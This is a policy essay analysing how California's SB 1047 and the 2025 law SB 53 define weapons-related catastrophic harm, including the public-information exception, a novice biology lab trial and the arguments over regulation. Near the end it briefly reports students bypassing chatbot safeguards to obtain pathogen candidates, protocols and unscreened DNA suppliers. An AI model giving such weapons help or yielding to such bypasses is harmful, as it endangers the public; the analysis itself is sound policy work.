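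AI models too small to be covered by the bill still counted as public sources. In August 2024 this included every model on the market, as thezvi pointed out, and the committee had estimated that the most advanced ones used about a tenth of the computation needed to be covered. The bill therefore treated anything GPT-4 would tell an ordinary user as public information. The 2025 law is stricter on this point because it does not count any foundation model as a public source, according to DLA Piper (2025).

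The scope of the exception could also have changed without an amendment. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have raised the computing threshold, and models that fell below the new threshold would have become ordinary public sources. That would have been reasonable if the agency had concluded that those models were harmless. Falling training costs would have had a similar effect without anyone judging the risk, as they would have under the earlier comparison test. Once a model that cost $90 million to train could advise weapon makers, its advice would have counted as publicly accessible, and the exception would have covered the same advice from a $500 million model.

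### The obscure virology papers

For example, Nathan Calvin wrote in his overview of the August amendments that under the new wording "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a biological weapon would be a critical harm. The exception covered only information that was accessible to an ordinary person without highly specialised skills.

In this example, every fact the model uses is already published. The model finds the relevant papers among thousands, picks out the results that matter and combines them into a plan that a beginner can follow. Under the June wording, the developer had a strong argument that the information was public, because anyone could have read the papers.

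Patent law could have supported a broad reading of "publicly accessible" in the June text of SB 1047, which did not say who had to be able to get the information. An inventor cannot patent what is already public, and American courts ask whether a document was "publicly accessible" to interested people with ordinary skill in the field. In 1986 a federal appeals court held in *In re Hall* that a single doctoral thesis indexed in a German university library met this test. A California court would not have had to follow patent law in interpreting SB 1047. The final text refers to an ordinary person, so a thesis that only a virologist would think to look for would no longer be enough.

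Even in June, one could answer the developer that the model's output is the plan, not the papers, and that the plan exists nowhere else. On this view, the exception never applied to a true synthesis. Calvin presented the August edit as a clarification, which is fair if one accepts this argument. Otherwise the edit was a real change, because the June text gave a court no help in choosing between the two readings.

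Either way, the edit made the definition of critical harm wider, or at least more certainly wide, because a narrower exception leaves more harms inside the definition. The word "materially", which the drafters added in the same round of amendments, made the definition narrower. The effect of the two edits depends on what the model contributed to an attack with mass casualties:

| The model's contribution | June text | Final text |
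|---|---|---|
| Repeats a page from a popular website | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tidies up the attackers' own notes | Arguably counts | Excluded, because the help is trivial |
| Combines specialist papers into a plan that a beginner can follow | Arguably excluded | Counts |
| Gives advice otherwise available only from a rival's covered model | Probably excluded | Counts |

For weapons, the wider exposure in the last two rows matters more than the relief in the second. Developers could already argue that tidying up notes did not create an unreasonable risk, but a model that makes difficult published science usable is close to what the bill's supporters feared most. So the August amendments made this part of the weapons rule stricter, even though they eased the bill overall.

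Several supporters' summaries leave out the exception's "ordinary person" limit. The Future of Life Institute writes in its guide that the definition excludes harm from information that is "already publicly available". thezvi quotes the exception in full but then paraphrases it without the limit, writing that information counts only if people could not have got it from sources other than covered models. Because of the limit, opponents who warned that a company could face duties over published science were right about the final text, at least where the science is too specialised for a lay reader.

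### Who is an "ordinary person"?

The bill does not define "ordinary person", and online commenters disagreed about the phrase's effect. On one view, the exception covers only what an ordinary person knows. Tort law often uses an imaginary person of ordinary prudence, who knows that ice makes roads slippery but has no special training. If the bill meant that person's knowledge, almost all chemistry and biology would have fallen outside the exception, and a developer would have had to treat a school textbook as a possible source of critical harm.

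As worded, the exception covers information that an ordinary person can look up, not only what they already know. The information must be "accessible" to an ordinary person "from sources", and nobody needs a source for what they already know. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that the bill covered only "marginal risks", meaning danger that the model adds, and gives bioweapon instructions that people can easily find with Google as an example of what the bill left out. An ordinary person does not already know such instructions, so this example must refer to information that people can look up.

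The opposite view is that the exception covers everything an ordinary person could find. This fits the word "accessible" better but is hard to reconcile with Calvin's example. Many virology papers are free online, and a lay person who knows the title can open one in a minute. If that were enough, the specialist knowledge needed to understand the paper would make no difference, but Calvin thought it did.

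The better reading lies between these two. Information is accessible if an ordinary person could, with reasonable effort, find it and understand it well enough to use it. The word "reasonably" supports this reading, which also accounts for both the Google example and the virology example. It is harder for developers to apply, because they can check whether a document is online much more easily than whether an ordinary person would understand it.

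Some cases are fairly easy on this reading. A $40 article written for general readers is accessible, since most people could pay for it. A page in Russian is also accessible, because free translation software is good enough for most purposes. A manual that exists only in one foreign archive is not accessible. A forum that anyone can join is probably public, even if its members discuss crimes, but an invitation-only forum is not.

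Smaller AI models complicate the exception. If a free chatbot that is not a covered model can already turn a virology paper into plain English, the paper may be accessible to an ordinary person. A covered model's information would fall outside the exception if the model gave usable help that smaller ones could not, such as a correct answer where they make mistakes. One defender of the bill overstated this requirement, arguing online that a covered model would almost have to do new intellectual work before its information counted. But the argument does show that "ordinary person" was a less demanding standard for developers than it looks, because an ordinary person can use smaller models.

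Critics also objected that the bill would treat AI models more harshly than human teachers. If a lecturer taught biology to thousands of students online and one of them used the lessons to make a weapon, the lecturer would normally not be liable, so critics asked why a company should be liable if its model explained biology equally well. The exception answers much of this objection. Once the lecture is online, its contents are accessible from a source other than a covered model, so the exception applies to a model that gives the same explanation. The model differs from the lecturer when it does something a recorded lecture cannot do, such as looking at one person's failed experiment and explaining what went wrong. A human tutor who did that for a stranger trying to grow a pathogen would also face scrutiny.

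A reader who commented on thezvi's guide wanted a much higher baseline, under which a model could do anything that human experts can already do. Models could then write computer viruses, which people also write, but could not design new biological viruses from scratch. The reader conceded that this baseline might be too dangerous outside computer security. It would have left most of the weapons clause without effect, because human experts have made nerve agents and biological weapons for decades. It would also have failed to cover a model that gives beginners an expert's abilities.

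The ordinary-person standard has an odd result when the attacker is an expert. Suppose a virologist asks a model to summarise papers that she could have found and understood herself. The exception does not apply, because an ordinary person could not have done this. The developer would instead have to argue that the harm was not "materially enabled" by the model, which only saved her some reading. That argument would probably succeed, but it would depend on facts about her case that the developer could not have known when it released the model.

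The bill also did not specify who had to prove that information was publicly accessible. In California, the party relying on an exception to a statute usually has to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have needed evidence from before the release.

### A laboratory trial with novices

One way to get such evidence is to give beginners a task and compare those who have an AI model with those who do not. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.

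In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus in a laboratory. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

Only 5.2 percent of people with AI and 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone completed the whole series, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis of the pooled results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get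 further through the intermediate steps.

A developer could have cited this result in support of the exception. If novices with a search engine do about as well as novices with a chatbot, the chatbot's information is probably available elsewhere in a form that ordinary people can use. The bill's test would have favored the developer more than the trial did, because the bill counted smaller AI models as public sources, while the trial's internet group had no AI. If a covered model adds little to the internet alone, it should add even less to the internet and a free chatbot together.

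But the trial measured success at the laboratory bench, and the exception concerns information. When nearly everyone fails, the groups can have similar success rates for two reasons. The internet may have contained everything the models provided, or the models may have given better advice that beginners lacked the skill to carry out. In the second case, the information was not accessible elsewhere. The AI group's progress through the intermediate steps hints that the models did add something, but it does not show whether that was new information or quicker access to existing information.

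The wide range of the pooled estimate is a problem for "materially enabled" too. At 1.4 times, a model would have made the difference in fewer than a third of the successful attempts, but at 2.62 times it would have done so in more than half, which is enough to satisfy even a strict but-for test. The trial's results are compatible with both figures.

The trial's tasks stood in for only part of one route to a weapon, so they provide no evidence about chemical weapons. A determined group with months to spare might also use a model better than volunteers do. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so a developer could not rely on the result for a stronger successor. It is also unclear which of those models would have been covered models under SB 1047, because companies rarely publish their training costs.

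A trial designed to test the bill's exception would need a third group, with access to the internet and to smaller models but not to the covered model. Comparing that group with one using the covered model would show what the covered model adds. The researchers would also have to judge the participants' written plans separately from their laboratory work, so that poor laboratory skills did not hide a difference in information.

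## Arguments for and against naming weapons in a state AI law

Several groups asked for changes to the definition without disputing that an AI law should mention weapons. The Future of Life Institute wanted weapons attacks to count even if they only damaged property, and Anthropic wanted to exclude American military operations. New wording could have met both requests. Other critics would have objected however the definition was worded, because they thought that California should not regulate AI's role in weapons at all or that it was too early to do so.

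Those objections came late. At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June 2024, according to CalMatters's transcript, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the definition of critical harm had not been at issue and that nobody had complained to her directly about how it described mass-casualty weapons. She took this as a sign of consensus, but people can agree that a mass killing is terrible without agreeing that a state should make software companies guard against it. In August, OpenAI and several members of Congress came out against the bill. They did not ask the Legislature to delete the weapons clause on its own, but some of their reasons apply especially strongly to it.

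### Whether the risk was speculative

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024). The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations told Newsom that the harms in the weapons clause were "theoretical", because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties.

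Supporters mostly accepted that last point. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the June hearing that current models did not pose these risks "but the next generation may". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely." The bill applied only to models trained with roughly ten times as much computation as any that existed. No experiment in 2024 could have shown directly whether such a model would be dangerous, so both sides had to extrapolate.

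The opponents cited weak evidence. NetChoice's coalition quoted research concluding that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. That may ease concerns about a model turning against people by itself, but a weapon maker only needs a model that already learned virology in training. Lofgren cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which concluded that the available research was too thin to show how much open models add to existing risks. That conclusion supports uncertainty about the risks more than it supports reassurance.

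Two experiments from January 2024 would have given opponents a better argument. The research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI compared 100 biologists and biology students working with or without GPT-4. Those with it gave slightly more accurate answers, though the difference could have been chance. Both studies tested only planning and knowledge, and only with models available at the time.

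Some supporters, by contrast, overstated the risk. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats on behalf of the sponsor Encode Justice, Sunny Gandhi wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". Practical help with one step is much less than the ability to guide someone through a whole attack, and the biosecurity expert who had just appeared before California lawmakers did not think models had that ability.

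### Kevin Esvelt's evidence

On 14 August, the day before the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided whether to advance the bill, lawmakers attended a demonstration of the threat. Kevin Esvelt, an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab and co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then spoke at a press conference about the bill. According to Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing*, he said that current models still made errors that would mislead a would-be attacker, and that the present risk was small but not zero. He thought that models might become good enough to pose a real danger in two to five years.

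Esvelt was mainly worried about pandemics. An attacker has to spread anthrax over a city to kill many people, but needs to infect only a handful with a pandemic virus. He acknowledged that not everyone in his field feared an AI that could advise someone on making a virus, but said many thought it plausible. Kagan, who was also there, argued that this disagreement was a reason to require testing.

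Kagan's argument depends on what testing costs. At the June hearing, Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and takes no position on legislation, estimated that such tests took a few weeks and cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. He said this was a single-digit percentage of the training cost for a model that cost $100 million to train.

Whether testing a model is worth the cost depends on the kind of attack it might prevent. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that testing costs $5 million and that each death prevented is worth $13 million, the Department of Transportation's figure. If the worst likely attack would kill 50 people, the tests are worth their cost only if they reduce its probability by at least about 1 in 130, which is a lot to expect from testing one model. If the worst likely attack is a pandemic that would kill a million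 people, a reduction of about 1 in 2.6 million is enough. The calculation leaves out the benefits lost by delaying or withholding a useful model, which would often be worth much more than the tests cost. Still, someone who takes Esvelt's pandemic seriously can support testing without believing the pandemic is likely.

Lofgren's complaint that testing methods were immature answers Kagan better than the claim that the harms are theoretical. She pointed out that no standard test existed for developers to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. A cheap test is of little use if it misses the danger, and it may give false confidence. But she was wrong that the bill required companies to follow NIST guidance that did not exist. Since June it had only required them to consider such guidance, and NIST had published a detailed draft in July.

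Wiener made a weaker argument at the same event as Esvelt. He asked why opponents who dismissed the dangers as "sci-fi" would bother to fight the bill, and answered that they knew the threat was real. But a company that thinks a danger is imaginary can still object to the cost of protocols, audits and lawsuits.

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) quotes Bengio calling the bill "a positive and reasonable step". Their opinion carries weight on how fast models might improve, but the question also depended on how hard it is to make a weapon, and neither of them is a biologist. Fei-Fei Li, an equally prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed the bill. In Brice's account, she objected that it would hurt smaller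 developers, which could be true even if Bengio was also right.

### What testers have found since 2024

The supporters' extrapolation has held up better than the opponents', at least about what models know. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In June 2025, after Newsom's veto, a group of experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the group saw more evidence of CBRN risk than it had in its March draft, and that developers had reported "capability jumps" in the months between.

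Developers produced much of this evidence themselves, and a cautious company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger has not shown that the danger exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose panel Bengio chaired, describes the same uncertainty. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The panel found it difficult to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still held people back.

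In the novice laboratory trial reported in 2026, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed a series of virology tasks. This suggests that beginners still faced substantial practical obstacles in mid-2025. The result does not refute Esvelt's forecast, because its two-to-five-year range had not yet begun, and newer models may do better.

Lofgren did not have this evidence when she wrote in August 2024, but it shows a problem with waiting for proof, as she and her colleagues wanted legislators to do. A developer could go from reassuring results to serious doubts about its own models in little more than a year, and SB 1047 had taken seven months just to get through the Legislature.

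### Whether weapons are a federal matter

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote that CBRN risks "have national security implications best managed by the federal government". It named the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House science office as the bodies with the knowledge to handle them. It argued that if states competed with these agencies for the few available experts, all of them would do the job less well. It suggested that states should deal with biased hiring, deepfakes, data centres and power plants instead.

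This argument is more persuasive for weapons than for any other harm in the bill. Much of what the government knows about nuclear weapons is secret, and so is its intelligence about who is trying to make biological ones. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office would normally have no access to either. Experts were also scarce. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how a new state office would find qualified staff, and Wiener answered that government would have to pay the salaries needed.

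On the other hand, the bill would have required developers to do the testing. California would mainly have had to check that they had been careful, not manage a weapons crisis. The Attorney General would have needed experts to challenge a developer's tests in court, but could have hired them for the case.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had objected to giving the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models responsibility for CBRN harms. But OpenAI did not dispute what the bill would have required developers to do about those harms.

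Two former defence officials also saw no need to leave the subject to the federal government. Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* lists endorsements of the bill from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence whose post had covered nuclear, chemical and biological defence.

The other reply was that Congress was doing nothing that California could defer to. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked the Chamber of Commerce's Ronak Daylami which federal rules on AI were enforceable. Daylami named none and said the state should wait to see what the federal work produced. According to CalMatters, Wiener told reporters he probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had regulated AI safety. Congress could still override California's law by later passing its own.

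Wiener overstated the point when he told the committee that nothing enforceable was coming from the federal government. President Biden's executive order directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their safety tests, though it did not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "duplicate the federal efforts", but little in those efforts restricted the release of models. OpenAI also relied on the order in its letter, and President Trump rescinded the order five months later.

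In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo (2024) also argued that a Californian restriction could not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model in another state. Anyone in California could then download it, so the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build CBRN weapons. They did not oppose state laws in general, and said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal interference.

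Wiener had already told the committee that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. Gandhi made the same point, adding that a company could avoid the bill only by giving up the world's fifth-largest economy. This is a good answer for large American developers, but not for a foreign company that does no business in California, and a single unrestricted release from such a company might be enough for a weapon maker. A federal law would have trouble with that company too, and only an international agreement would deal with it properly.

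### Weapons crimes and physical controls

Making a weapon of mass destruction was already a serious crime under both the California Penal Code and federal law. NetChoice's coalition argued that legislation holding "bad actors directly responsible" could deal with any misuse of AI. On this view the weapons clause added nothing, because a person who built a nerve agent would already face prison.

But the clause applied to developers. A company that carelessly releases a model able to instruct a poisoner has not committed a weapons crime, and it cannot be an accomplice to a plan it doesn't know about. Bauer-Kahan told her committee that the choice was between preventing a harm and waiting until it exists, which she called "the current model of law".

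She exaggerated a little, since weapons laws also punish possession and attempts. But the police have to find the weapon maker before they can enforce those laws. A plot with a dozen specialists gives them informants and suspicious purchases to follow. If a model can replace most of the specialists, the police have fewer chances to notice the plot. The threat of prison also means little to an attacker who expects to die.

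Lofgren and Eshoo proposed a different form of prevention, federal rules on the physical tools that a weapon maker needs. Pathogens and precursor chemicals are easier to track than advice, and such rules work whether the advice came from a model, a book or a colleague. The rules are compatible with a duty to test models, and a careful government might want both.

California has since considered this approach. An analysis by the California Legislature (2026) describes AB 1864, a bill that would bar companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, from doing business in the state unless they followed a federal framework for screening orders and customers. The maximum penalty would be $1,000, which is small for a measure against biological weapons. Two members of Congress had said two years earlier that such controls were a federal job, but the bill would make the federal framework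 binding under state law.

### Present harms

The House Democrats wrote that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and largely ignored misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. Lofgren's own list also included discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs. These harms were better documented in 2024 than AI-assisted weapons.

This objection to the weapons clause holds only if the clause drew attention or legislation away from other problems. Gandhi agreed that present harms needed legislation and called for a "both/and" approach, which the Legislature took. Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper told Roll Call that Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, on subjects including deepfakes, data transparency and labelling. He also said that the veto of SB 1047 had "received all the attention", so the critics may have been right that the bill crowded other problems out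 of the public debate, though they were wrong that it kept the Legislature from acting on them.

### Uses and models

NetChoice's coalition said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, compared this to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around their product. Its example of misuse was a third party who fine-tunes a model on CBRN data that the original developer never used. The August amendments had narrowed the original developer's responsibility in such a case, but the developer remained answerable if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

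Regulating how AI is used makes sense for most applications. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the state can set rules for the bank. This approach works worst for weapons, because the user is a criminal who hides what he is doing and has no licence to lose. The developer, however, can test the model for the danger beforehand. The engine comparison also partly fails, because a model, unlike an engine, can explain to its user how to build the weapon.

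The objection is stronger for models that have nothing to do with weapons. A witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company told the June hearing that someone could use his forecasts to choose a dry day for starting a forest fire. He admitted that the bill did not cover his current model but thought he might one day spend $100 million on training. Helping an arsonist would not fall under the weapons clause, and a forecaster could easily show that its model had no chemistry capabilities. The forecaster would still have had to write a protocol, be able to shut the model down and pay for audits. A rule based on the kind of model as well as its size would have exempted it from these requirements. Newsom made a related complaint in his veto message.

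### A weapons expert on the Board

None of these arguments changed the weapons clause, but Wiener's August amendments did change the bill's oversight board. The June text had created a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. No member was required to have weapons expertise. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced that the Board would grow to nine members and gain expertise in CBRN weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety.

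The new seat's documented origin is a promise Wiener made to the privacy committee in June to flesh out the Board's structure and responsibilities. The committee did not say that this should include weapons expertise, so the choice of CBRN remains unexplained, although it matches the first item on the bill's list of harms. OpenAI complained in a letter that state bodies lacked the necessary knowledge, but it sent the letter six days after the change was announced. The House Democrats wrote on the day of the announcement, so neither letter could have caused the change. Lofgren's earlier letter did not mention the Board.

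The seat might have done little to improve the state's handling of weapons risks. The expert would have had one of nine votes on the rules on computing thresholds and audits, and no special access to federal secrets. The same amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have worked on these questions full-time. Kagan told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the August changes had improved the bill but still asked the Assembly to reject it.

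## The veto and the wording of the 2025 law

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. None of his reasons concerned the weapons clause or the definition of critical harm. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) contains no reference to weapons, "critical harm" or "mass casualties". Its closest terms are "catastrophic harm" and "a major catastrophe". Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

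### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main objection was to how the bill chose which models to cover. It selected them by training cost and number of computations, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

For chemical weapons, at least, he had a point. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's 2025 AI safety law, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. No model had reached SB 1047's computing threshold even by 2024, so the bill would not have covered this one. However, the system only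 produced a list of molecules, and someone would still have to make one of them to have a weapon.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes sense for a model that forecasts the weather, but not for weapons. Someone trying to make a nerve agent would probably ask a chatbot questions, and answering questions is one of a chatbot's most basic functions.

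Newsom's last reason bears most directly on the weapons clause. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing, and opponents had attacked the evidence on weapons in particular. But he did not side with those who called the danger theoretical, writing that he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve" or who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He thought a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should manage CBRN risks, but Newsom evidently did not think this ruled out a state law.

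### The definition in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group to study how to regulate the most advanced models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes.

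The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either outcome must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the things the law lists, the first of which is providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

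| Point | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted | Related complaint or request in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Meta: the bill relied on standards that did not exist |
| Money | $500 million, but not for weapons | More than $1 billion, weapons included | Future of Life Institute: count property damage from weapons |
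| Acts with a weapon | Creation or use | Creation or release | None |
| The model's part | "Caused or materially enabled" the harm | "Expert-level assistance"; the developer's conduct must "materially contribute" | Chamber of Commerce: developers cannot foresee every misuse |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it without a covered model | Excluded if available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model | Privacy committee: online information might come from another AI |
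| Government operations | Not excluded from the definition | Lawful federal activity excluded | Anthropic: exclude military and intelligence operations |
| Other grave harms | Included | Not included | Anthropic: delete the catch-all |

Most of these changes match requests made in 2024, but that does not prove that the requests led to them. The privacy committee's analyses of SB 53 trace parts of the definition to the working group's advice and to concerns that opponents raised in 2025, but do not link any of its phrases to an objection from 2024. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates", not its definition.

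The Legislature also became more cautious about the evidence. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, the bill's findings then referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including biological attacks. In the enacted findings, this wording became "there is concern", and SB 1047's phrase "weapons of mass destruction" does not appear.

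### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The 2025 law's figure of 50 fills the most obvious gap in SB 1047's weapons clause, which gave no number. The figure was 100 until July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection halved it without explaining why.

The committee's summaries describe the threshold as more than 50 deaths, but the enacted text also counts serious injuries. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would fall far short of the threshold on deaths alone, but the critical and severe cases would take it just past 50. At the July figure of 100, meeting the threshold would have depended on whether the moderate cases were "serious", which the law does not define.

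SB 53 also applies its financial measure to weapons, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted SB 1047 to do. A dirty bomb that closes a port and injures nobody can now count if the losses exceed $1 billion. The committee's analyses do not explain why the measure was extended to weapons or why the figure is twice SB 1047's.

The anthrax letters of 2001 would still be a borderline case. They infected too few people to meet the new casualty threshold, so only the financial measure could apply, and estimates of the damage range from below to above $1 billion. The developer could also argue that the letters were two incidents, since the sender mailed them in September and October. The July version of the bill covered a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included both mailings, but the enacted text covers only "a single incident".

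The drafters were clearer about which losses count. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen money should qualify. A fall in the value of shares does not, under a late amendment described in the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without the amendment, a biological attack that hurt three people might have passed the threshold, because investors' panic at the news could have cut the stock market's value by billions.

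SB 53 also removed the doubt about whether a weapon's creation, like its use, had to result in casualties. It puts the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition's opening words, which apply to every item on the list.

### Expert-level assistance

SB 1047 included a test of how much a model's help mattered to the attack. SB 53 keeps a version of that test in the phrase "materially contribute" and adds one for the quality of the help. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each ability listed in the definition would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. The committee wrote that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the user in making a new pathogen. It presented the definition as a response to the working group's advice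 on marginal risk.

This is the best-documented link for any of the new wording. The 2025 wording follows similar logic to the causal test that the same committee removed from SB 1047 in June 2024, but it does not require a developer to imagine a world without large models.

Under the new wording, a model that translates a chemist's emails to suppliers is clearly not giving expert-level help with a weapon. But the wording may also exclude some help that matters. Suppose a model with the knowledge of an average biology student gives a beginner the one hint he needs. The model has materially enabled the attack in SB 1047's sense, but its help was not expert-level. The 2025 law does not define an expert, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether a model that performs like a competent laboratory technician gives expert-level help.

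In 2024, one reader of thezvi's guide proposed that models should be free to provide anything a human expert could obtain. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, since its weapons item covers help as good as an expert's.

The word "release" suits gases, germs and radioactive dust better than nuclear weapons, which are detonated. A court would be unlikely to excuse a developer on that ground, but the word is no improvement on SB 1047's "use". Like the earlier bill's wording, the 2025 wording does not mention the theft of a finished warhead.

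The word "assistance" also leaves a small gap, since a model that makes and releases a nerve agent without instructions is not assisting anyone. The second item on the list should cover this case because it includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a human had committed it.

That second item also covers cyberattacks, but only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July text had included assisting in a cyberattack, and SB 1047 had included giving precise instructions for one. The definition therefore no longer covers a hacker who directs every step of an attack with a model's advice. Only the weapons item still covers advice to a person who stays in charge, such as a poisoner.

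### The exceptions

SB 53 had no exception for public information in July. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the author had since added one, along with the exception for lawful federal activity, "to address opposition concerns". The committee meant opposition to SB 53, though trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed both SB 53 and SB 1047.

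The new exception in SB 53 does not refer to an "ordinary person". A comment on the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* had objected that a company could be liable for public information if an ordinary person could not have obtained it. SB 53 addresses that objection, because if a model repeats a specialist paper almost word for word, the information is available in a substantially similar form even if few people could understand the paper.

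Combining many papers into a plan is different, because the plan may not exist in that form anywhere else. The committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and identified four, and the chatbots had given them detailed protocols and suggested DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The names of the four pathogens were almost certainly available elsewhere in much the same form, so the exception would cover them. It probably would not cover advice that combined the protocols with a choice of suppliers.

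The 2025 law's exception is stricter about sources than SB 1047's, because it does not count even small foundation models as public sources. But a foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised chemistry model is not one, and its published results could still count as a public source.

SB 53 also fixes SB 1047's badly worded exception for a model combined with other software. The new exception applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm itself, so it does not cover a chatbot that writes weapon instructions that another program merely displays.

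The 2025 law's exception for lawful federal activity is broader than the one Anthropic requested in 2024, because it covers more than military and intelligence operations. It does not cover foreign governments, so a model that helped another country make a chemical weapon could pose a catastrophic risk under the law, as it could have caused a critical harm under SB 1047.

### Vagueness and the choice of models

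*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly's analysis of the text of 2 September, quotes a letter in which the trade association Chamber of Progress calls the definition "vague and overreaching". The association objects to the words "materially likely", which are in neither the July text nor the enacted one, so the letter was probably about an earlier draft. Its complaint about evading human control, another item on the list, still applies to the enacted law, which does not specify how a model would have to evade control. Its criticism is weaker for the weapons item, which now has a number of victims, a dollar figure and a standard for the model's help.

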